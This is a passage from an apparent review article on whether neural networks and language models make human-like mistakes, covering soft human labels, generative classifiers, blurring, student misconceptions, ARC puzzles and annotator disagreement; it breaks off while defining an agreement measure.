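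The researchers had human answers only for CIFAR-10's 10,000 official test pictures, so they trained the networks on those and measured accuracy on the 50,000 official training pictures. They split the 10,000 pictures into ten groups and trained every network ten times, each time on 9,000 pictures with a different group held out. Nine thousand pictures are few for such networks, which helps explain why accuracy was well below the usual level for CIFAR-10. They also tested the networks on less familiar sets of pictures. The least familiar set had zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer".

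| Test | Hard labels | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on the most distant set | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy on the most distant set | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The gains in accuracy were small, but they appeared for every network on every test set. Peterson and colleagues had predicted that human answers would help more as pictures became less familiar, and the gain did grow from one percentage point to two. However, the networks made about three times as many errors on the least familiar set, so the share of errors removed fell from 6% to 4%.

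Lower confidence could explain much of the fall in cross-entropy, which looks like the more impressive result. Cross-entropy here is measured against the correct class, so a network that is confidently wrong gets a very high loss. Peterson and colleagues found that the networks trained on human answers were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Temperature scaling has a similar effect, so this isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement. With two classes, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.97 and one of 0.80 to 0.67. Networks are usually less confident in their wrong answers to begin with, so scaling lowers their confidence in those answers more.

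Second-best accuracy is better evidence because temperature can't affect it. It was about 5% higher on average for the networks trained on human answers, so their ranking of the classes had become more like people's.

### Comparison with other soft labels

Any soft label makes a network less certain, so the benefit might not require human answers. Peterson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They first trained the eight networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, then trained them further on 9,000 of the other pictures with different kinds of label.

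One alternative, mixup, blends two pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. These soft labels don't reflect which classes look alike, since a cat is as likely to be blended with a truck as with a dog.

Another alternative used a single soft label for each class. The researchers averaged the human answers over all the cat pictures and gave every cat picture that average, then did the same for the other nine classes. These labels show that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs, but not which cat pictures they mistake.

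The table shows the published cross-entropies averaged over the eight networks. The last column is for CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 newer pictures chosen to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Labels in the further training | Against human answers | Against the correct class | Against the correct class, newer pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
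| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| One soft label per class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Human answers for each picture | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| One human answer, drawn anew each time | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Training on human answers for each picture gave the best match with people, so the networks did learn something about individual pictures. But training on just ten labels, one per class, gave about two thirds of the improvement over hard labels, and about four fifths on the newer pictures. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning which classes people tend to confuse, or just from being less certain.

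Peterson and colleagues write that mixup was less effective than any method using human information. That is true on average, but three of the eight networks (both ResNets and DenseNet) matched people better when trained with mixup than with the class labels.

For the last row of the table, each time a picture came up in training, the network was given one hard label drawn at random from the human answers for that picture. Over many passes, each label appeared about as often as people had chosen it, so this worked as well as training on the whole distribution.

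None of these alternatives changes only the network's confidence. Tao and colleagues later did that with temperature scaling. Fitting a single number, the temperature, to human answers lowered a ResNet-50's cross-entropy against people's answers from 0.69 to 0.29. The two studies used different networks, but 0.29 is close to the average of 0.31 for the fully trained networks here. Without a comparison that changes only confidence, we can't tell from the cross-entropies in the table how much the networks learned about which wrong answers people give.

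### Resistance to adversarial attacks

Peterson and colleagues also expected human answers to make networks harder to fool, because the answers contain information about where people draw the boundaries between classes. They first tried the fast gradient sign method, which changes a picture $x$ in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss on the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, in this case 4 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

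After the attack, the networks trained further on hard labels averaged 20.8% accuracy, and those trained on human answers averaged 24.5%. Training on human answers gave higher accuracy for five of the eight designs, lower for two and the same for one. The largest gain was 12 percentage points. Cross-entropy was about half as high, at 2.8 instead of 5.7, but the networks were still wrong on about three quarters of the pictures. Much of the difference in cross-entropy may just mean that they were less confident in their wrong answers.

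Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within the limit. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on hard labels and 1% for those trained on human answers. The loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on human answers, and Peterson and colleagues concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack successfully.

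Researchers would not accept that conclusion now. They judge a defence mainly by how many pictures a network still gets right under the strongest available attacks, and 1% amounts to no defence. A slow rise in loss can also mean that the network's gradients are a poor guide for the attacker, in which case another method may still succeed. A common test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and counts a picture as right only if all four fail. Networks trained on attacked pictures can keep about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1%, because the limit was on the total change to a picture rather than on the change to each pixel, but the gap is very large. Training on human answers makes networks somewhat more resistant to a weak attack but doesn't protect them from a strong one.

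### Learning from doubt or from corrected labels

Training on human answers can correct a wrong label as well as reflect ambiguity. Suppose a digit's official label is 1, but four of six people see a 7 and two see a 1. Replacing the official label with these proportions trains the network to treat the digit as ambiguous and to favor 7 over 1. If the network becomes more accurate, either change could be the reason.

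In May 2026, Pavlovic and colleagues separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of adding human doubt. They trained networks on the original labels, on hard labels showing the new majority answer, and on the full human distributions. Switching from the original labels to the majority labels only corrects the labels, while switching from the majority labels to the distributions only adds doubt, because the most common answer stays the same.

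The researchers picked about 3,000 pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST. In Ambiguous-MNIST, a network had produced each picture by blending two digits, and the labels came from another network's probabilities. The selection deliberately mixed easy, ambiguous and hard pictures. Each of the 480 annotators judged about 70 pictures, for an average of six judgments per picture. Annotators had to get three obvious digits right for their answers to count.

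The new majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST pictures and about 33% of the blended ones. Annotators disagreed on 40% of the MNIST pictures and 81% of the blended ones. Both MNIST figures would probably be much lower for the full dataset, which consists mostly of easy digits.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks, each from six random starting points. The most accurate was LeNet, an early convolutional design. The table gives the range of accuracy gains across the three networks, in percentage points. The new majority answer counts as correct.

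| Test pictures | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from human distributions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, correcting the labels made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain came from including the annotators' uncertainty. On the blended pictures that annotators agreed about, most of the gain came from the corrections. Anyone who compared only the original labels with the human label distributions would have attributed the whole improvement of 16 to 20 points to the uncertainty.

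The MNIST gains are uncertain because there were fewer than 200 disputed test pictures. LeNet's gain of 2.9 points amounts to five or six pictures. The gains on the disputed pictures were statistically significant for two of the three networks.

CIFAR-10H is probably closer to MNIST than to the blended digits, since people chose the official class about 95% of the time. The 2019 accuracy gains therefore likely came largely from capturing people's doubt about the images. But the gains were only one or two points, so even a small number of corrected labels could account for part of them.

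### Better calibration and steadier confidence

Human distributions improved the match with people much more than they improved accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human answers and each network's probabilities, where lower is better. These are LeNet's results:

| Training labels | MNIST, annotators disagreed | Blended, annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
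| Original | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| New majority | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Human distributions | 0.67 | 0.48 |

When annotators agreed about a picture, LeNet's divergence was almost the same whether it was trained on majority labels or human distributions. Averaging over all the pictures would therefore have understated the benefit of human distributions for the disputed ones.

The blended digits also provide a test that the CIFAR-10H experiment lacked, because their original labels were already soft but came from a network. These labels gave the worst match with people. LeNet learned them well, agreeing with their top class on 88% of the disputed test pictures, but it agreed with the human majority on only 56%, compared with 65% after training on human distributions. So soft labels don't necessarily bring a network closer to people, though this result covers only one way of making them, and a better method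 might help.

Lower confidence again explains some of the improvement. LeNet's average confidence on the disputed MNIST pictures was 0.96 after training on majority labels and 0.79 after training on human distributions. But the network's confidence also matched annotators' uncertainty more closely. The correlation between its confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.70 with human distributions, compared with −0.47 with majority labels. Lowering confidence equally on all pictures would not have strengthened the correlation much. However, these correlations were measured on pictures used in training, so the network may partly have been reproducing labels it had already seen.

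Pavlovic and colleagues also report that training on human distributions was more stable. When they trained the same network from different starting points, its confidence about a given disputed picture varied less. This is probably because a hard label pushes the network towards high confidence even on an ambiguous digit, where different runs may settle on different answers. A soft label gives every run the same moderate target.

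Accuracy did not become more stable. On the disputed test pictures, it varied more between runs when networks were trained on distributions of human labels than on majority labels in four of the six combinations of network and digit collection. Six runs are too few to measure this variation well, but the claim of stability should cover only confidence.

The researchers found a similar reduction in variation on CIFAR-10S, a set of stated probabilities for CIFAR-10 pictures, using four network designs, including a small vision transformer. They also conclude that about six careful judgments per picture are enough for training, compared with around fifty in CIFAR-10H. This is plausible because a network learns from thousands of pictures at once, so sampling errors in individual labels tend to cancel out. Testing a model on a particular picture still takes more answers.

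### Classifying pictures by generating them

Human answers are expensive to collect, so a training method that produced human-like mistakes without them would be more useful. One candidate is generative training, in which a model learns what pictures of each class look like well enough to produce new ones. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning it learns only to tell the classes apart.

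Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three models that make pictures from text into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. They classify a picture like this:

1. Add noise to the picture.
2. Have the model remove the noise, guided by the text "A bad photo of a dog". Repeat with "cat", "truck" and every other category.
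3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original picture.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest average distance.

In symbols, the answer is the category $k$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, k, t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the picture with an amount $t$ of random noise $\varepsilon$ added, and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction. The weight $w_t$ is larger for small amounts of noise. The distance approximately measures how improbable the picture would be if it belonged to category $k$. If all categories are equally common, the category that makes the picture most probable is also the most probable answer. The third model, Parti, builds pictures piece by piece and can calculate this probability directly.

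Jaini and colleagues tested the models on the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. The table includes shape bias, measured on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Shape bias is the share of answers that named the shape among those that named either the shape or the texture. People average 96%.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
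|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Imagen's error consistency was the highest any model had achieved, although nobody had trained it to classify. All three generative models (Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti) had a shape bias close to people's, but only Imagen's errors were more human-like than CLIP's. Stable Diffusion's error consistency matched ViT-22B's, and Parti's was lower. Because the other two models did not do as well, generative training was probably not the main cause of Imagen's result.

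Shape bias is a poor substitute for error consistency because it ignores every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture. A model that named the shape on 99 images, the texture on one and something irrelevant on 1,100 others would have a shape bias of 99%.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training leads models to ignore fine texture, so they trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24. When they added noise to the test pictures too, shape bias reached 78%, but error consistency fell to 0.18. Accuracy also fell, to 0.43, which limits how high error consistency can be.

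Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the three generative models also differed from the other classifiers in size, training data and the network that processed the text. Prompt wording can also matter a great deal. CLIP's shape bias was 57% when it averaged over 80 prompts and 80% with a single prompt. The method is also impractical for everyday use because it has to reconstruct the picture for every category.

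### Blurring the picture instead

The models also received pictures of different sizes. Stable Diffusion received them at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, but the tested version of Imagen takes only 64 by 64. Shrinking a picture that much acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps broad areas of light and dark but discards fine edges and texture. Wolff and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that this filtering, not generative training, had made Imagen's mistakes more human-like.

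The idea was tested on an OpenCLIP model, which is discriminative. The test pictures were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again, and the model was given no new training. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35, higher than Imagen's 0.31. A Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, raised it to 0.37 at the best strength. Stronger blurring lowered error consistency again, but shape bias kept rising.

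The result for shrinking is more convincing than the one for blurring because Wolff and colleagues took the size of 64 by 64 from Imagen, whereas the blur strength of 0.37 was the best of several they tried on the same test. They also fitted a filter directly to the human results and concluded that low-pass filters are probably the best kind. They fitted the filter's 12,544 parameters to fewer than 12,000 images and kept none back for testing, but they forced the filter to be smooth, which reduces the risk that it fitted only chance patterns.

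These experiments show that a discriminative model can match or beat Imagen's error consistency without generative training. They don't prove that shrinking the pictures caused Imagen's own score, because this version of Imagen can't take larger ones. Imagen and OpenCLIP are also different models, and OpenCLIP already scored 0.28 on sharp pictures. But Imagen was the only generative classifier that stood out, and it also received the smallest pictures, so generative training is no longer needed to explain its result.

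Removing detail during training seems to help less. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on blurred pictures had slightly higher error consistency than ordinary ones, but it stayed well below 0.2. Blurring the test pictures instead gives the model roughly what people could make out in 200 milliseconds, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine mistakes may come from the detail available to each.

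### Mixing generative and discriminative training

To isolate the effect of generative training, researchers need networks that differ only in that training. In May 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained such networks using joint energy-based models, a method for deriving a generative model from an ordinary classifier.

The method uses a property of softmax. Logits of 4, 3 and 0 give the probabilities 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and so do logits of 2, 1 and −2, because subtracting the same number from every logit changes nothing. An ordinary classifier makes no use of the overall level of its logits. A joint energy-based model uses it to represent how probable the picture itself is:

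$$p(x) \propto \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The first set of logits gives a sum of 75.7 and the second gives 10.2, so the model treats the first picture as about seven times as probable as the second, although it classifies them identically. The probability of a picture and its class together then splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Discriminative training improves the first part. Generative training improves the second by raising the sum for real pictures and lowering it for pictures the network generates. The network generates these by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the sum, with some random noise at each step.

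A number $\alpha$ sets the balance between purely discriminative training ($\alpha = 0$) and purely generative training ($\alpha = 1$). Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using the same design and training pictures for each. They rescaled the generative part so that neither it nor the discriminative part would dominate.

On CIFAR-10H, the network with $\alpha = 0.8$ had the lowest cross-entropy against the human answers, without training on any of them. On the 17 sets of altered images, error consistency with people was highest with $\alpha$ around 0.5 to 0.6. For comparison, the researchers give a cross-entropy of 0.55 and an error consistency of about 0.39 between people, although a model's cross-entropy could be lower than 0.55. Even the best mixtures had lower error consistency with people than Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

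An intermediate balance between the two kinds of training was also best on four other tests. The best values included 0.6 for judging which of two distorted pictures looks more like the original, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision needs both kinds of training, in proportions that depend on the task.

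Tests that require naming a class are unfair to the purely generative network ($\alpha = 1$), which never learns which logit belongs to which class and so gives arbitrary answers. It was bound to do badly on CIFAR-10H and on error consistency, however human-like the rest of its processing was. Among the networks that had learned the classes, shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, and an intermediate $\alpha$ comes out best on that test only when accuracy is also taken into account.

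The finding that some generative training is better than none is more secure, but it has other possible explanations. Networks with ordinary training are overconfident on CIFAR-10H, and generative training may only have reduced that overconfidence. Fitting a temperature to each of the 11 networks before comparing them would test this, and second-best accuracy would show whether the order of their guesses had changed. Error consistency is sensitive to accuracy, which also varies with $\alpha$. The results on altered images come from only two training runs at each setting.

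All the networks in a given test received pictures in the same form, so differences in picture size can't explain why some did better. But generative training could still teach a network to ignore fine detail, which would have much the same effect as blurring. Chang Ortega and colleagues saw signs of this when they had the more generative networks adjust a picture to make it more probable, and the fine texture faded while the overall shape remained. If blurring the test pictures made the purely discriminative network do as well as the best mixture, a preference for coarse detail would be enough to explain the benefit of generative training.

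## Whether language models err as people do

A language model writes text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When it chooses among fixed options, as in a multiple-choice exam, it works as a classifier. Suppose an exam asks what forces act on a ball at the top of its flight, ignoring the air, and 60% of students correctly answer "gravity alone", 25% answer "gravity and the leftover push of the throw", 10% answer "no forces" and 5% answer "only the push". These shares are a human response distribution, which researchers can compare with a model's probabilities for the four options, as they do for images.

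The options on a multiple-choice test change from question to question, unlike the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so researchers have to compare answers question by question. Test writers choose wrong options to match common misconceptions. A model trained on text in which people state or discuss those misconceptions may well choose the same wrong options as people.

### Students' wrong answers

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this on 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas, including mathematics, biology and physics. At least 50 students had answered each question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average. The models came from two open families, Llama and Qwen, and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them).

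The researchers obtained each model's probabilities in two ways. In one, the model saw the question with all four options and they read off its probabilities for the letters A to D. In the other, it saw only the question, and they calculated how probable it found the wording of each answer:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid q, x_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Averaging avoids penalising long answers. Softmax then turns the four scores into probabilities.

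For each question, Liu and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities for the three wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. They also checked how often a model that answered incorrectly chose the students' most common wrong answer. Picking at random among the wrong options would match that answer a third of the time.

| Model | Correlation, letters | Correlation, wording | Questions wrong, letters | Chose students' top error, letters | Chose students' top error, wording |
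|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.34 | 0.13 | 794 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1,259 | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 561 | 58.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.35 | 0.18 | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |

The correlations are moderate with letters and weak with wording. For Qwen 72B with letters, Kendall's tau was 0.30, which means the model put roughly 65% of pairs of wrong options in the same order as students did, compared with 50% by chance. Model size made little difference with letters, where Qwen 7B had a higher correlation than Llama 70B. With wording, the correlation rose steadily from the smallest of these models to the largest.

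Even the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52% of its mistakes. Qwen 72B did so in 59%, but the increase does not necessarily mean that larger models are more like students. The smaller model missed 1,781 questions and the larger one 435, and the few questions that a strong model misses may have unusually tempting wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also give each mistake an alignment score, which is the share of students who chose that wrong answer divided by the share who chose the most popular one. If 30% of students chose B, 20% chose C and 15% chose D, a model that answered C would score 0.67. With letters, the models averaged between 0.73 and 0.80. These scores are closer to chance than they look, because picking a wrong answer at random would average 0.72 in this example and, judging from the published results, about 0.62 on the real questions.

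The study doesn't report how students themselves would score, but its results allow a rough estimate. About 54% of the students who got these questions wrong seem to have chosen the most popular wrong answer, and a randomly picked student would have an alignment score of about 0.80. The models' wrong answers are therefore nearly as typical as a single student's. The correlations are less impressive partly because they cover every question, including those on which the model gives the wrong answers only tiny probabilities.

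It is unclear why letters produce a much better match than wording. Liu and colleagues suggest that students compare the options with one another, which a model can do only if it sees them all. The wording score also depends on how common a phrase is, whatever the question. With letters, a model may instead prefer certain letters, whatever the options say. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested for this by rotating the options. Across 24 models, this preference was the largest pattern in the errors beyond overall skill, but the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. That model was also in the student study, where it had the lowest rate of choosing the students' most common error with letters (49%).

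The models may also have learned about typical student mistakes from teaching materials. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) asked models to predict which wrong answers students would choose. The models were moderately good at picking the most common wrong answer and much worse at picking the least common. This would make sense if teaching materials discuss common misconceptions but rarely mention wrong answers that few students choose.

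*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a physics test that had never been online, to rule out familiarity with the questions. The test has 21 questions on relative motion, many with drawings, and 267 first-year physics students had taken it. The researchers asked each of three models every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, GPT-5.2 73% and the students 62%. When a model answered incorrectly, it usually chose the same wrong option each time, whereas the students' wrong answers were spread over several options.

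However, asking one model 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 30 students, and a student with a firm misconception would also keep giving the same wrong answer. Better evidence of a difference is that the models mostly failed by misreading the drawings, not by misapplying physics. GPT-5.2 misread the drawing in one question about adding velocities and got it wrong all 30 times, although about 84% of students got it right. The results also depended on GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had turned off. On another question, its accuracy rose from 7% to 90% with reasoning set to high.

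### Mistakes on abstract puzzles

In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), solvers build their own answers, so their mistakes aren't limited to a set of options as they are in a multiple-choice test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and build the "after" grid for a new example. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer made the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

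LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used an automatic method to find rules that could have produced such mistakes:

1. Start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. Show a language model this program and someone's wrong answer, and have it propose changes to a few lines.
3. Run each changed program, and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. On larger grids, up to two squares may differ.

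The human answers came from a collection with more than 1,700 participants. The researchers left out probable slips, such as blank answers and grids with only one or two wrong squares. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was run at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering. The method found programs for 49% of the human mistakes and for 52% to 63% of each model's mistakes.

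Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple. The same method produced shorter programs for wrong answers than for correct ones. People and models also shared their most common type of mistake, which was to apply the right operation but base it on the wrong property, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | How much shorter the programs for mistakes were | Mistakes based on the wrong property |
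|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 14 points | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12 points | 64% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 19 points | 62% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 23 points | 49% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 29 points | 43% |

The human figures cover a wider set of puzzles than the models', so small differences in the table mean little. The trend within GPT-OSS is more reliable because only the effort changed. At lower effort, its mistaken rules were simpler, and more of its mistakes had no recognisable connection to the correct rule.

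People and models differed more in how their rules depended on the order of the examples. Some mistaken rules fitted part of the evidence, as in the puzzle with the red shape. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, 41% of people's partly fitting rules matched the first example or examples and 17% matched the last. The pattern was weaker for GPT-OSS at high effort, at 36% and 22%. Rules from the other three model configurations did not consistently match the first examples more often than the last.

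LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may check a rule against the examples in order and stop too soon. Alternatively, the puzzle designers may have put the simplest examples first, so a simple rule would fit the early ones. If so, the models' partial rules should show the same pattern, and most didn't, although the comparison with models covered only 56 puzzles.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had made a mistake, using the operations that the mistake's program added or removed. Given one human and one machine mistake on the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked the machine's as more machine-like 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 68% to 77% for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, but only 57% to 63% for the two configurations that were more accurate than people, which was not reliably above chance.

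That does not show that the better models err just as people do. These models made fewer mistakes, which left less to learn from, and counting operations describes a rule only coarsely. The method also looks only for programs close to the correct one. About half of the mistakes, possibly the strangest, are missing from the comparison, which may make people and models look more alike than they are.

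People and models also found different puzzles hard. Across the puzzles, people's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34. A model can therefore make human-like mistakes on puzzles that most people solve.

### Tasks on which people disagree

Unlike an exam question, the question of whether a comment is hateful or a reply is sarcastic may have no right answer. Researchers call disagreement "human label variation" when it comes from reasonable differences in interpretation rather than carelessness. A model can predict the majority's label without predicting how many people would choose it. With two labels, the majority label is the same whether 51% or 100% of people choose it. In this invented example, two models estimate what share of people would call a comment hateful.

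| Comment | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Model A gets the majority label right on all three comments, but its estimates are off by 0.30 on average. Model B gets the third comment's majority label wrong, but its average error is 0.07. Model A assigns every majority label a probability of 1, so it is perfectly calibrated against those labels, but its confidence can't be used to find contested comments.

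Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models predict both the majority label and the spread of people's labels for hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They either asked a model directly what share of people would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted its answers. Asking directly gave better estimates of the spread in more than 90% of comparisons, but counting answers was usually better for predicting the majority.

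The study also compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same base. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, had taught the R1 models to reason at length. On texts that strongly divided people, the R1 models gave better estimates in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, results were mixed, and the R1 models estimated the shares better slightly more often than the chat models did. Reasoning itself was probably not the problem, since asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their estimates in about 70% of comparisons.

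The researchers read 40 cases in which an R1 model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the R1 model focused on the labelling instructions and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage that assumption.

Neither kind of model did well on the most contested texts, those on which between a third and half of the people disagreed with the majority. A program that always answered "half" would be off by at most 0.17, while the models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the prompt. The models weren't told that the texts were contested, but identifying such texts is part of the task.

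Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the best large model on all the emotion data and some of the other data. Larger size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement. Prompting a model to consider several viewpoints has a similarly limited effect. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried this with four small open models on hateful, offensive and abusive language. The prompts helped the models predict the majority label, but the models still reproduced the range of human judgments poorly, even when the prompt included labelled examples.

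Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, used 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral") instead of a yes-or-no question. They had each of four models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times and compared the answers with those of three to five people per comment. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's was 0.45 to 0.59, where 0 is a perfect match. The models were only slightly more uncertain where people disagreed more, and the correlation between the entropy of their answers and that of people's was 0.20 to 0.24. A small RoBERTa model trained on the same collection matched people better, with a divergence of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47.

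The models matched people's judgements best on gratitude and love, which writers often express in words such as "thanks". They did poorly on approval and realisation, which a reader usually has to infer. Three of the four models also predicted disapproval much too often.

Some of the divergence comes from the human data, because three to five people per comment give only a rough estimate of how opinion is split. The researchers don't report how much two groups of that size would differ from each other. They also included far more comments with complete disagreement than occur naturally. RoBERTa's lower divergence shows that the large models could have done better, though RoBERTa may have seen some of the test comments in training.

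Results from political science are more favourable to the models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political-science studies, such as whether a statement concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers and 13 models each labelled 100 texts per task, following the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among the people and, for every model except the oldest, 0.47 to 0.64 between the model and the people. On the other seven, it averaged 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 between those models and the people.

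The models disagreed with the coders more often on texts that divided the three coders. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched the remaining coder 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. With two labels, the remaining coder must agree with one of the other two when they split, so the 66% is how often a model matched the majority label. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

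The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts, and clearer instructions reduced much of the disagreement. More precise rules for one task raised alpha between people from about 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models to between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Unclear instructions had evidently caused many of the apparent errors by people and models on this task.

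The human standard was fairly low, because the coders had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably agree more often, and the models might then fall short of it. The study also tested whether a panel of 13 models is divided over the same texts as people, whereas the other two tested whether one model can estimate the share of people who would choose each label. A panel can be useful for finding contested texts even if none of its models can estimate those shares.

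Even the panel of models was less divided than the coders. On texts that split the coders in the more reliable tasks, the models disagreed about as much as they would if 11 gave one label and two gave the other. Three coders are too few to show the true split among people, but the result raises the possibility that models agree with one another even where people don't.

### Whether models resemble one another more than people

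Goel and colleagues developed a measure of how similar two language models' mistakes are, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Unlike error consistency, it distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes account of how sure the models were. Its observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

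$$c_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid n)\,p_2(o \mid n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $p_1(o \mid n)$ and $p_2(o \mid n)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$ on question $n$. For the agreement expected by chance, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answers. If every question has $k$ options and each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones, then

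$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

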